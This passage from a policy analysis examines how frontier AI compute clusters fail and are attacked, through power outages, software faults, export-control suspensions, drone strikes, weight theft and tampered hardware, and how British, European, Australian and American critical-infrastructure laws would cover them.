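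The design could also make a run less dependent on any one building. Meta keeps each group within a single data centre and spreads the groups across nearby data centres, so a run might continue at a slower pace if one building went offline. But Salpekar and colleagues designed the system for failed chips and servers, and losing a building would remove many groups at once.

It is less clear whether this could work over long distances. The Uptime Institute calls spreading training across sites for resilience a "non-starter" with current model designs, because the chips must exchange results with very little delay. Yet Microsoft has linked campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. The Uptime Institute may still be right about resilience. Microsoft links its sites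 because the largest jobs are outgrowing the power and space at any one of them. If a job needs both sites to run, losing either one stops it, so the second site adds a point of failure and provides no backup.

Some faults corrupt a run without stopping it. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. If such an error enters a checkpoint unnoticed, restarting from that checkpoint restores the error too, so the developer has to go back to an older one. A continuity duty would not prevent this loss, because the cluster keeps running while the error spreads.

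### Interruption and destruction

A power cut leaves the chips and the checkpoints intact, but a fire, a flood or an attack might destroy both. O'Neil warns that if an entire site goes down, the developer can lose the model and have to start again, but this would happen only if every checkpoint were stored at that site. A full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly 28 terabytes for a model with two trillion parameters. A 100-gigabit-per-second fibre link could copy that to another site in under 40 minutes.

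A developer could limit the loss to hours of work by keeping a recent checkpoint at another site, at little cost compared with the price of the cluster. If officials wanted to protect training runs, requiring this would achieve more than requiring generators. The checkpoint would be another copy of the weights that someone could steal, so the second site would need to be as secure as the first.

Replacing the cluster itself takes much longer. The available times come from different companies and cover different kinds of work:

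| What needs restoring | Reported time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A set of main switchgear | Two days | Meta, after an explosion and fire at a substation in March 2022 |
| Two substation transformers | Three months | Meta, after both overheated in September 2023 |
| Two data-centre buildings | 12 months | Crusoe at Abilene, with crews working around the clock |
| Five data-centre buildings | Two to three years | Meta's Prometheus campus |
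| Membrane halls | Months | Meta's Prometheus campus |

The times for Prometheus come from Futurism. Meta's three-month figure is for restoring transformers at an existing substation. New large transformers could take longer, because manufacturers generally build them to order. The servers stayed on in both of Meta's incidents because the buildings had other power supplies. Meta's engineers say that failures this severe would be catastrophic for a membrane hall, which has only one power supply.

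The time needed to replace the chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has the computing power of about a million H100s. Oracle would have to reorder the chips in competition with every other company building a cluster, and the wait would depend largely on what priority Nvidia gave the order. A builder could have a membrane hall ready in months and still have few chips to install.

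At Abilene, Crusoe would lose its buildings, Oracle would lose its chips, and OpenAI would lose the use of the cluster, which Epoch AI expects to be OpenAI's largest. Who paid would depend on their contracts and insurance. OpenAI could resume training elsewhere from a saved checkpoint, but it would have to displace other work there, and its next model might arrive months late.

The public harm would still be modest, since existing models would keep running. It would be greater if the government was counting on the new model, for example to find flaws in its own software before a foreign state did. A disaster that destroyed several training sites at once could also set back a whole country's developers by a year or more. That risk is a better reason to include training sites in a critical-infrastructure regime than any short interruption, but it does not show that each site is vital, because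 the harm would come from losing much of the country's capacity.

### When a working service fails

The best-documented recent failure of a large computing service was in the ordinary cloud. Amazon's servers in Northern Virginia had problems for about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

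The cause was a hidden defect in software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. When the software failed, programs could no longer find the database. InfoQ (2025) reports that customers had trouble starting new virtual machines and running other kinds of program. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the failure disrupted Prime video streaming and Amazon Music and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

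Generators and spare cooling pumps would not have prevented any of this, because the fault was in software. An AI service that relied on a cloud database to check who its customers were could fail in the same way, even if all its chips were working. A regime that counted a site as resilient because it had two power feeds would overlook such dependencies.

The outage revived a debate among Amazon's customers about whether to keep copies of their systems in several regions. A second region helps only if it does not rely on the part that failed in the first. Moving everyone there at once is also risky because, according to the Uptime Institute, automatic rerouting can overload networks and make other services fail.

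AI sites have had physical failures too. The winter outage at Abilene took several buildings offline on a campus that runs both training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. The outage delayed any training under way by days and forced any inference there to move to another site or stop.

Critical-infrastructure status could help a site through a long power cut, because in some countries, the Uptime Institute notes, it will help operators get priority for fuel. During the 2025 blackout in Spain, Airbus's data centre in Madrid ran critically short of diesel because its suppliers had too many customers to serve. Fuel priority could matter a great deal to a site serving hospitals, but it would not help a training hall without generators.

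### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for nearly three weeks. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, requiring Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

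Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026) explains that the company's other models remained available throughout. Customers could send their work to the older Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference in ability between the two models. For routine writing or coding, that difference may have been small. A customer that had chosen Fable 5 for a task Opus 4.8 could not do would have had to wait, do the task by hand or try another developer's model.

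There are no reliable public figures on how many customers switched to a competitor. Such figures would be a poor measure of dependence anyway, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only two or three days when the order came, and few organisations can build a new model into essential work that quickly. The same order a year later could have done much more damage. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, from the law firm Steptoe, sensibly concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model.

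The restored service was somewhat different. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had agreed to block some cybersecurity queries and send them to Opus 4.8. A security team that had planned its work around Fable 5 might therefore still have been unable to do some of that work in July. Subscribers also got fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*.

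No cluster failed in this episode, and a continuity duty would have conflicted with the government's own order. The case is still useful as a contrast with a physical disaster. The order took away a model but left the chips working, so Anthropic could use them to run Opus 4.8 for the displaced customers. A fire at a cluster would destroy the chips, though the model would survive if there were copies elsewhere. The fact that customers could easily move to another Anthropic model in June therefore doesn't show whether they could do so after the loss of a large site.

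### Spare capacity and rival models

Whether a developer can still serve all its customers after losing a site depends on how busy its other sites are. If it has ten equal sites, the remaining nine can take on all the lost site's work only if all ten were running at 90 per cent of capacity or less. With three sites, the limit is about 67 per cent. The American Security Project estimates that about 1 per cent of data-centre capacity is available, which suggests there is little room to move the work elsewhere.

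A shortage of computing power need not shut down a service completely. Meta can turn off its most resource-intensive features in an emergency, and it tests its plans by deliberately disconnecting parts of its own infrastructure. An AI developer could similarly limit free users first, shorten answers or send simple questions to a smaller model. It could also take chips from training, since delaying a training run does less harm than disrupting a service. For a hospital that uses the service, the order in which the developer cuts off customers may matter more than the number of spare chips.

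To switch to a rival, a customer needs a contract, permission to send its data to the new company, and tests showing that the new model does the job well enough. A programmer can change coding assistants in an afternoon, but a bank may need months to approve a model for loan decisions. The rival also needs spare chips, and after a big outage many customers would try to switch on the same day.

Developers already buy computing power from competitors. Axios reports that Anthropic buys it from Musk's Colossus 1 and Google from Colossus 2. These deals show that one company's models can run on another's machines, and that a failure at a single site can affect two rivals at once. For such a deal to work as emergency cover, the companies would have to agree on it in advance and keep chips idle or running work that can be stopped at short notice.

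The public interest in keeping inference running varies with the customer. A regime could require a hospital or bank to keep a second model ready and a way to work by hand. This would cover fires, software faults and government orders, while no duty on the cluster could cover all three. The cluster operator's duty could then be limited to telling important customers how it would ration capacity if a site failed, and following that plan when one did.

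### Clusters as a danger to the grid

A cluster that stops suddenly can also harm people who never use AI, because the abrupt drop in electricity demand can destabilise the grid. Voltage and frequency rise, and if they rise too far, other equipment disconnects to avoid damage, which can spread the disturbance.

In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid almost at once. According to the Uptime Institute, voltage fluctuations had led many data centres to disconnect, and the surplus power nearly caused a blackout. The institute describes a similar near miss in Ireland in December 2022. These were ordinary data centres, many of them owned by different companies. Colossus 2, a single AI cluster of 946 megawatts, could remove almost two-thirds as much demand as was lost in Virginia.

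Backup equipment contributes to sudden drops in a data centre's demand on the grid. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that battery systems, cooling drives and protective settings can cut a campus's demand during a very short disturbance. A battery that switches on when the voltage dips keeps the computers running, but it takes their demand off the grid when the grid is already disturbed. A continuity duty that only required each cluster to protect itself could therefore make the region's supply less stable. Several countries are writing connection rules that require data centres to stay connected through wider swings in voltage.

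Training also makes a site's power demand swing sharply, even when nothing has failed. The chips work in step, so they all pause together to save a checkpoint or exchange results. During the Llama 3 run, such pauses could change the site's demand by tens of megawatts in an instant, and Meta expected the problem to grow with larger models. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that the swings are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected.

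Microsoft and its suppliers have developed three ways to steady a cluster's power demand. Software gives the chips extra work during pauses, the chips limit their own power use, and on-site energy storage smooths out the remaining swings. Storage avoids the electricity wasted on extra work.

In September 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, recommended practices for connecting and studying large loads. Grid companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures, so on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was the third alert at the highest level in NERC's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

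The alert sets out seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies, covering how they model, test, monitor and protect against large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the companies "must implement" them. However, Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the actions are not mandatory standards and that NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring them. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert within a week and answer 33 questions by 3 August. The alert places no direct duty on the owner of a cluster, though a utility could demand changes as a condition of connecting it.

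In its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), NERC also proposed registering large computing loads as a new kind of entity that would have to follow its reliability standards. Registration would address the danger better than designation as critical infrastructure, because the duty would depend on how a site behaves electrically.

### Harm by site and event

The table assumes that the developer keeps copies of its weights and checkpoints at another site.

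| Site and event | Who is harmed | How soon | What would restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a chip or cable fails | The developer | Within seconds or minutes | A spare machine and the last checkpoint |
| Training: a three-day power cut | The developer, then customers waiting for the new model | Chips stand idle immediately, and the model is about three days late | Power, checks on the equipment and the last checkpoint |
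| Training: the site is destroyed | The owners of the buildings and chips, the developer, and possibly a government relying on the next model | Immediately for the owners, and over months for others | Another cluster, or new buildings and chips after a year or more |
| Inference: a site fails and others have room | Users, briefly | Seconds | Redirected traffic |
| Inference: a site fails and others are full | Users, above all those who cannot work by hand | Seconds for the service, and hours or days for the work that depends on it | Rationing, chips taken from training, or repairs |
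| Cloud region: shared software fails | Customers of every service that depends on it | Minutes | A software repair, or a copy in an unaffected region |
| Any site: a government order withdraws a model | Customers who need that particular model | Immediately | An older or rival model until the order ends |
| Any large site: demand suddenly leaves the grid | Other electricity users in the region | Seconds | Grid operators rebalance supply and reconnect the site gradually |

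## What attackers want from a cluster

An attacker may want to shut a cluster down or to copy what it holds. A thief benefits if the cluster keeps running, because there will be newer models to steal later. Critical-infrastructure regimes developed around the danger of shutdowns, so they may do little to prevent theft.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The best-documented attempt to stop data centres by force began on 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its buildings in the United Arab Emirates and that another damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and in some places firefighting water did further harm, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

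Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones. The zones lie within 100 kilometres of one another, but each has its own power, cooling and networks so that one can fail without taking the region down. But the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Rented machines, file storage and databases failed. The delivery company Careem, two payments firms and several large banks, including First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported disruption.

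Amazon first described the trouble as a localised power issue, then said recovery could take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. On 1 April Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain again, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire there (News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026)). That month a second Bahraini zone failed, and the whole region went offline. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain, but neither Amazon nor Bahraini or American officials had responded when Euronews (2026) reported the claim.

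On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Work continued on the other two Emirati zones. Amazon promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Most customers avoided the permanent data loss. Amazon urged them to leave after the first Bahraini zone failed, and most did so before the second failed, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The weeks between the two failures probably saved more data than the region's spare zones did. The harm from the strikes also stayed fairly local, though it lasted for months. By comparison, Amazon's software fault of October 2025 disrupted services far beyond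 Virginia for less than a day.

Iran gave a military reason for striking Amazon's site in Bahrain. Its Fars News Agency said the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Guards said Amazon hosted American military work there, and Amazon declined to comment. The American military does run some work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but nobody has shown publicly that any of it ran in the damaged buildings. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data.

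### From cloud sites to AI clusters

The damage in March shows that a state at war will attack commercial data centres, and that a design meant to survive one failure at a time can break down under a deliberate attack. But the three damaged buildings were ordinary cloud sites, so their loss doesn't show that Iran would choose an AI campus over a bank's servers, or what a country would suffer if a training run stopped.

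A frontier cluster would be at least as exposed. Data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep out people on the ground, but much of their cooling and power equipment stands in the open. An attacker can disable a site without hitting the computer halls, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out after the strikes. Frontier clusters produce more heat in less space than ordinary cloud sites, so they can tolerate less damage to their cooling. They are also more concentrated. Amazon had spread its Emirati region over three zones, while the Abilene campus has more than 800 megawatts of computing equipment in one place.

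Permanent data loss is less of a worry, because a finished model normally exists at every site that serves it, whereas a Bahraini company's records may have existed only in Bahrain.

The October strike on Yandex's data centre in Sasovo came closer to an attack on a frontier cluster because the building housed AI supercomputers, though that does not prove Ukraine was aiming at them. Iran has openly threatened a frontier cluster. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

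According to six unnamed people in the same report, the Emirates are rethinking the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. They may spread later phases around the country, build some halls underground and put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The designers are also adding interceptors and jamming equipment. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned and that it continued to review the details. The government seems to have taken the threat seriously enough to consider redesigning one of the largest AI projects outside the United States.

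### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

A developer may not notice that someone has copied its model weights, because it still has them, whereas it would notice a fire that destroyed its cluster. It also can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. The thief can duplicate the file, move it abroad and run it on any suitable chips, and the developer can't switch it off or see how it is being used.

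Running a stolen model is cheap compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), while the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million. A thief also escapes the monitoring and restrictions the developer applies to paying customers.

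RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers before someone posted the weights online, so no one had to break into a data centre.

A stolen model loses some of its value with age. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued, after two years, or three halvings, a rival could match a stolen model with an eighth of the original computing power. The theft would give a competitor a temporary lead, but a model that helped criminals break into hospitals would stay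 dangerous as long as the hospitals remained vulnerable to the attacks it could produce.

### The five security levels

For its 2024 framework, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. They range from ordinary hacking and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Many avoid the data centre, for example by going through an employee's account. The experts rated how feasible each method was for attackers at five levels of capability, and RAND defined a matching security level for each.

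| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers trying many targets at random |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
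| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | Dedicated teams with immense resources and methods made for one target |

A company can reach level 2 with good conventional practice, including encryption, guarded buildings and outside testing, but a dishonest employee could still take the weights. At level 3 the company keeps the weights in a few central places and gives fewer people access, and only through software that makes copying difficult. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one mistake doesn't expose the weights. At level 4 it isolates the storage further and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

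The speed limit works because weights are large. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. A thief could copy that over a 100-gigabit link in a little over five minutes. Through an outlet limited to one megabyte a second, it would take about 46 days. That outlet could still deliver about 250,000 tokens of text a second, enough for thousands of users. A thief could speed up the copying by compressing the file or using several outlets, but the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

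This defence conflicts with protection against bombs and fires, which requires a recent copy at another site and a fast connection to send it there. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a route to theft and advises companies to limit and monitor the places that hold weights. Spreading a cluster across a country, as the Emirates may do, also gives guards more sites to protect. Developers can reduce the conflict by encrypting each backup before it leaves, storing the keys elsewhere and requiring several people to approve any use of the backup. A continuity rule that required more copies without these safeguards would make theft easier.

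### How secure the developers are

There is little public evidence about how secure the developers actually are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels. They think companies could reach the third level while still operating like normal businesses, but the top two might require government help, for instance with vetting staff. These are judgements about what is practical. The researchers did not inspect and grade companies, so nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers could tell from their work whether the weights at Abilene are safe from a criminal gang, let alone a foreign state. IFP's case for Special Compute Zones rests on a more pessimistic view of the developers.

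Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models cheaper to build or more capable, are also worth stealing. The 2026 RAND report on these insights lists 44 ways to obtain them. An insight may be short enough to explain in conversation, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop an engineer from revealing it at a conference. The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their work requires. At the highest security levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would slow the research. Almost all of this protection would apply to offices and people, which a law that designated the cluster as a site would not cover.

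RAND concludes that the requirements and resources American critical-infrastructure sectors receive do not consistently make them secure against foreign states. It cites a 2023 American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. RAND's conclusion is a serious objection to designating clusters as critical infrastructure to prevent weight theft, since some of these sectors have had government support for decades.

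### Tampered equipment

A hostile supplier, or someone who has broken into an honest one, could alter equipment before it reached the cluster. The change might help someone steal weights, corrupt a training run or cause a breakdown at a chosen moment. At level 3, RAND expects companies to monitor their entire supply chain, including the air conditioners, and at level 4 to have experts audit the code in their hardware. These levels are only a partial guide to preventing sabotage, because RAND designed them to prevent theft and did not cover corrupted models or outages.

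Sabotage of this kind would be hard to recognise in a large cluster. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly nearly eight times a day without any known attack, so a few more stoppages might pass for ordinary faults. Investigators would be more likely to detect sabotage if they could compare failures across companies that bought the same part, but few competitors will arrange this on their own. Some strategists also expect rival states to use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from racing ahead in AI.

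### Matching threats to duties

In the table, state defence includes both air defence and counter-intelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies.

| Threat | Incident reporting | Intelligence sharing | Baseline standards | Continuity planning | State defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical strike | Little use, since the damage is obvious | Helps if the warning leaves time to move work | Can protect cooling and power equipment | Helps most, through copies and spare capacity elsewhere | Air defence may stop the attack |
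| Grid attack | Helps grid companies warn other sites | Helps grid companies prepare | Can make the site disconnect and return safely | Helps inference much more than training | Helps mainly by protecting the grid |
| Weight theft | Warns others but cannot recover the copy | Helps before the theft | Helps most | Does nothing, and extra copies add risk | Counter-intelligence helps, air defence does nothing |
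| Insider | Helps if companies report suspicious approaches | Can identify foreign recruiters | Helps most, through vetting and narrow access | Helps against sabotage but not theft | Counter-intelligence helps, air defence does nothing |
| Tampered hardware | One discovery can alert every buyer | Can identify a compromised supplier | Helps, through inspection and tracing of parts | Helps if replacements come from a different supplier | Counter-intelligence may help, air defence does nothing |

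Intelligence sharing is useful against every threat in the table, which strengthens ARI's case for it. Agencies could share much of this information without designating a new sector, if they had the staff to do it and companies had people cleared to receive it. Warnings also have to reach the right company. Crusoe, which owns the buildings at Abilene, can do little if spies are recruiting an OpenAI engineer, but it needs to know if a supplier of cooling pumps is compromised.

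Reporting rules depend on the victim noticing the attack. The American act of 2022 covers serious losses of confidentiality as well as stoppages, so it would probably apply if hackers copied the weights of a company in a covered sector. But the 72-hour reporting deadline starts running only when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. By then a report may help other developers fix the same weakness, but it will not limit the damage from the stolen model.

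Baseline standards help most against theft and insiders. They require a statute, which could set a RAND security level for the most capable models, wherever developers kept them. Congress would have to choose the level carefully, because higher levels require more disruptive measures. Requiring Level 5 for every model would waste money on protecting models that freely available alternatives could soon match.

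Air defence is the only protection that operators could not easily provide for themselves. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Guardian that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. Interceptors are scarce in wartime, and commanders would have to take them from air bases, cities or power stations. A cluster that served air-traffic controllers might justify diverting interceptors, while a training site with a checkpoint stored elsewhere would have a weak claim. The decision would depend on what each site was doing that week, so including data centres on a list of critical sectors would not settle which ones to defend.

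Counter-intelligence would add more at most American clusters, which are far from any front line. Agencies could vet the staff with the widest access, warn companies about particular recruiters and help them check suppliers. Vetting can also harm employees, since some foreign nationals could lose access to their work because of where they were born. A company might refuse vetting for that reason if it remained voluntary.

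### Whether the label deters attack

By designating a cluster, a government might also protect it, since this would warn foreign governments that an attack would have serious consequences. A United Nations norm supports such a warning. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not conduct cyber operations that violate their obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report, but the norm is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

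The norm against attacking critical infrastructure has a discouraging early history. On 23 December 2015, the day the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An electricity grid is clearly critical infrastructure. Governments can still cite the norm when they blame an attacker or impose sanctions. This may deter some attacks, but deterred attacks leave no record from which to measure the effect.

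The label has some value for this purpose. A second group of experts confirmed in 2021 that each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. If the United States designated AI compute as critical, it could say that a cyberattack on an inference cluster broke the norm, and other governments would find it harder to reply that they had never considered the site critical. The Emirates or Britain could make the same claim about clusters on their own territory.

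But the norm would not cover most of the threats in the table. It concerns cyber operations, so it excludes drone strikes. It also excludes the theft of weights, because copying them leaves the cluster working. A site that only trains models does not yet serve the public, so an attacker could argue that stopping it impaired no service. Under another norm from 2015, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains. That norm applies better to tampered hardware and does not depend on designation.

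Publicly designating a cluster as critical infrastructure could help an attacker choose a target. The United States keeps its list of the most important individual assets secret, perhaps partly for this reason. The extra risk is probably small for frontier clusters, because anyone can find most of them in satellite images and company announcements. Iran had a map that purported to show the site of Stargate UAE before its location was public. The prospect of failure or retaliation is more likely than a designation to deter a foreign government, and the United States can threaten retaliation without designating anything.

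### Military use and lawful targets

A building labelled civilian can still be a lawful target in war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, allows an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but governments widely accept its basic definition of a military target as customary law that binds every state.

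A data centre that helps to select targets for air strikes could meet both conditions, even if a bank rents machines in the same building. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the strike if that harm would be excessive. It would also have to take feasible precautions, including checking that the site was a military target. A developer's offices, or another of its clusters, would not become targets just because they belonged to the same company.

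Iran's position is broader than this rule. According to NDTV, Tehran maintains that any facility in the Middle East that the American military uses for strikes on Iran is a legitimate target. But whether a strike is lawful also depends on the advantage from destroying that particular site and the harm to civilians. If Iran attacked the Bahrain site to identify its military role, as the wording from Fars implies, that raises a further doubt, because the law requires an attacker to do what it can to establish that role before striking. Outsiders cannot settle whether the strikes were lawful without knowing what ran in the buildings and what Iranian commanders knew.

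The American government reads the rule more broadly than many of its allies do. It includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war, such as oil exports that pay for it, as well as those that contribute directly to the fighting. An enemy could use that reading to justify attacking a frontier cluster whose revenue or research supported the American war effort. Even on the narrower reading, a training site might qualify through its purpose, meaning its intended future use, if the developer were building a model for the armed forces. The claim would be weaker for a general model that the military might buy.

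Cloud computing makes these judgements harder because operators can move military work to a different building within minutes. A site could become a lawful target and lose that status within days, without any visible change. Interceptors placed beside a cluster are also a military target themselves, and an attack on them could damage the civilian machines nearby.

A government could protect civilian users better by separating military work from theirs than by designating the building they share as critical infrastructure. Under the 1977 treaty, states should keep civilian objects away from military ones as far as they can. That could mean running military models on dedicated machines at separate sites, as the Pentagon already does with much of its sensitive work. Separation would also limit how training clusters could be held in reserve for emergencies. If officials assigned the same cluster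 to hospitals and the armed forces, an enemy could have lawful grounds to attack it just when the hospitals needed it.

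## Which clusters a legal test would catch

Legislators who want to protect frontier clusters, or to place duties on them, need a test that separates them from thousands of other buildings full of computers. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and the United States have each written or drafted a test that could apply. Three invented sites show how differently these tests would work:

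- A training campus draws 1 gigawatt. One developer owns it and uses it only to train its own models.
- An inference site draws 100 megawatts. A developer owns it and sells a finished model's answers to hospitals and ministries.
- A rental site draws 300 megawatts. Its owner rents machines by the month to many AI companies.

### The British and European tests

Britain's 2024 designation of data centres set no minimum security standards. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would place security duties on any data centre whose "rated IT load", the maximum power available to its computing equipment, is at least 1 megawatt. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts for a site run on an "enterprise basis", meaning it only provides computing for its owner's or manager's business. One megawatt would supply about eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell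 chips, so all three invented sites are far above both thresholds.

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee debated it in early September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled a further amendment on 19 October, about cyber incidents involving AI. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* places the bill at report stage in the Lords, close to the end of its passage, and no news of Royal Assent has appeared. The thresholds appear unchanged so far, since Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, which discusses the Lords amendments, gives the same two figures. Even after Royal Assent, ministers would need to make regulations before the data-centre duties took effect.

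The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers companies, generally medium-sized or larger, that provide data-centre services, and it sets no power threshold. These services consist of structures for housing, connecting and running IT equipment, together with their power and cooling. A recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read the directive, excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes the British scope as mirroring NIS2, but Britain would regulate an in-house site once it reached 10 megawatts.

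### The Australian and American tests

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors and requires owners to register their assets, report cyber incidents and manage risks (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026, *From Frontier to Shadow AI*). Whether a data centre falls under the Act depends on whose data it handles. A commercial site qualifies if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to store or process data for government bodies. It also qualifies if it mainly handles business-critical data for companies responsible for other critical assets, such as large hospitals or power networks. In either case, the site qualifies only if the operator knows about this use.

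The American test applies to companies and is still a draft. CISA's proposed rule for the incident reporting act (CIRCIA) would cover organisations above the small-business size limit in any of the 16 sectors. It would also cover some types of organisation regardless of size, such as hospitals, communications providers and certain defence contractors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

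CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Its final scope is therefore unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Companies had complained that the draft covered too many organisations. At public meetings, CISA did not commit to narrowing it but repeatedly asked for concrete ways to refine the criteria for each sector, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026).

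A frontier developer would probably count as an information technology company, since it sells software and online services. But the draft rule's sector descriptions come from older planning documents, many from 2015, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes. The officials who wrote those plans were not trying to define sectors for regulation, and selling access to large models was barely a business then.

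### The three sites compared

| Site | United Kingdom (bill) | European Union (NIS2) | Australia | United States (draft CIRCIA rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus, 1 GW | Covered, at 100 times the in-house threshold | Probably not covered, as an in-house site | Not covered, because it handles no customers' data | Developer probably covered |
| Inference site, 100 MW | Covered | Probably covered, but perhaps only as a cloud service | Covered if hospitals and ministries are its main users and the operator knows it | Developer probably covered |
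| Rental site, 300 MW | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered, unless its main tenants are public bodies or critical operators | Owner probably covered, and each tenant assessed separately |

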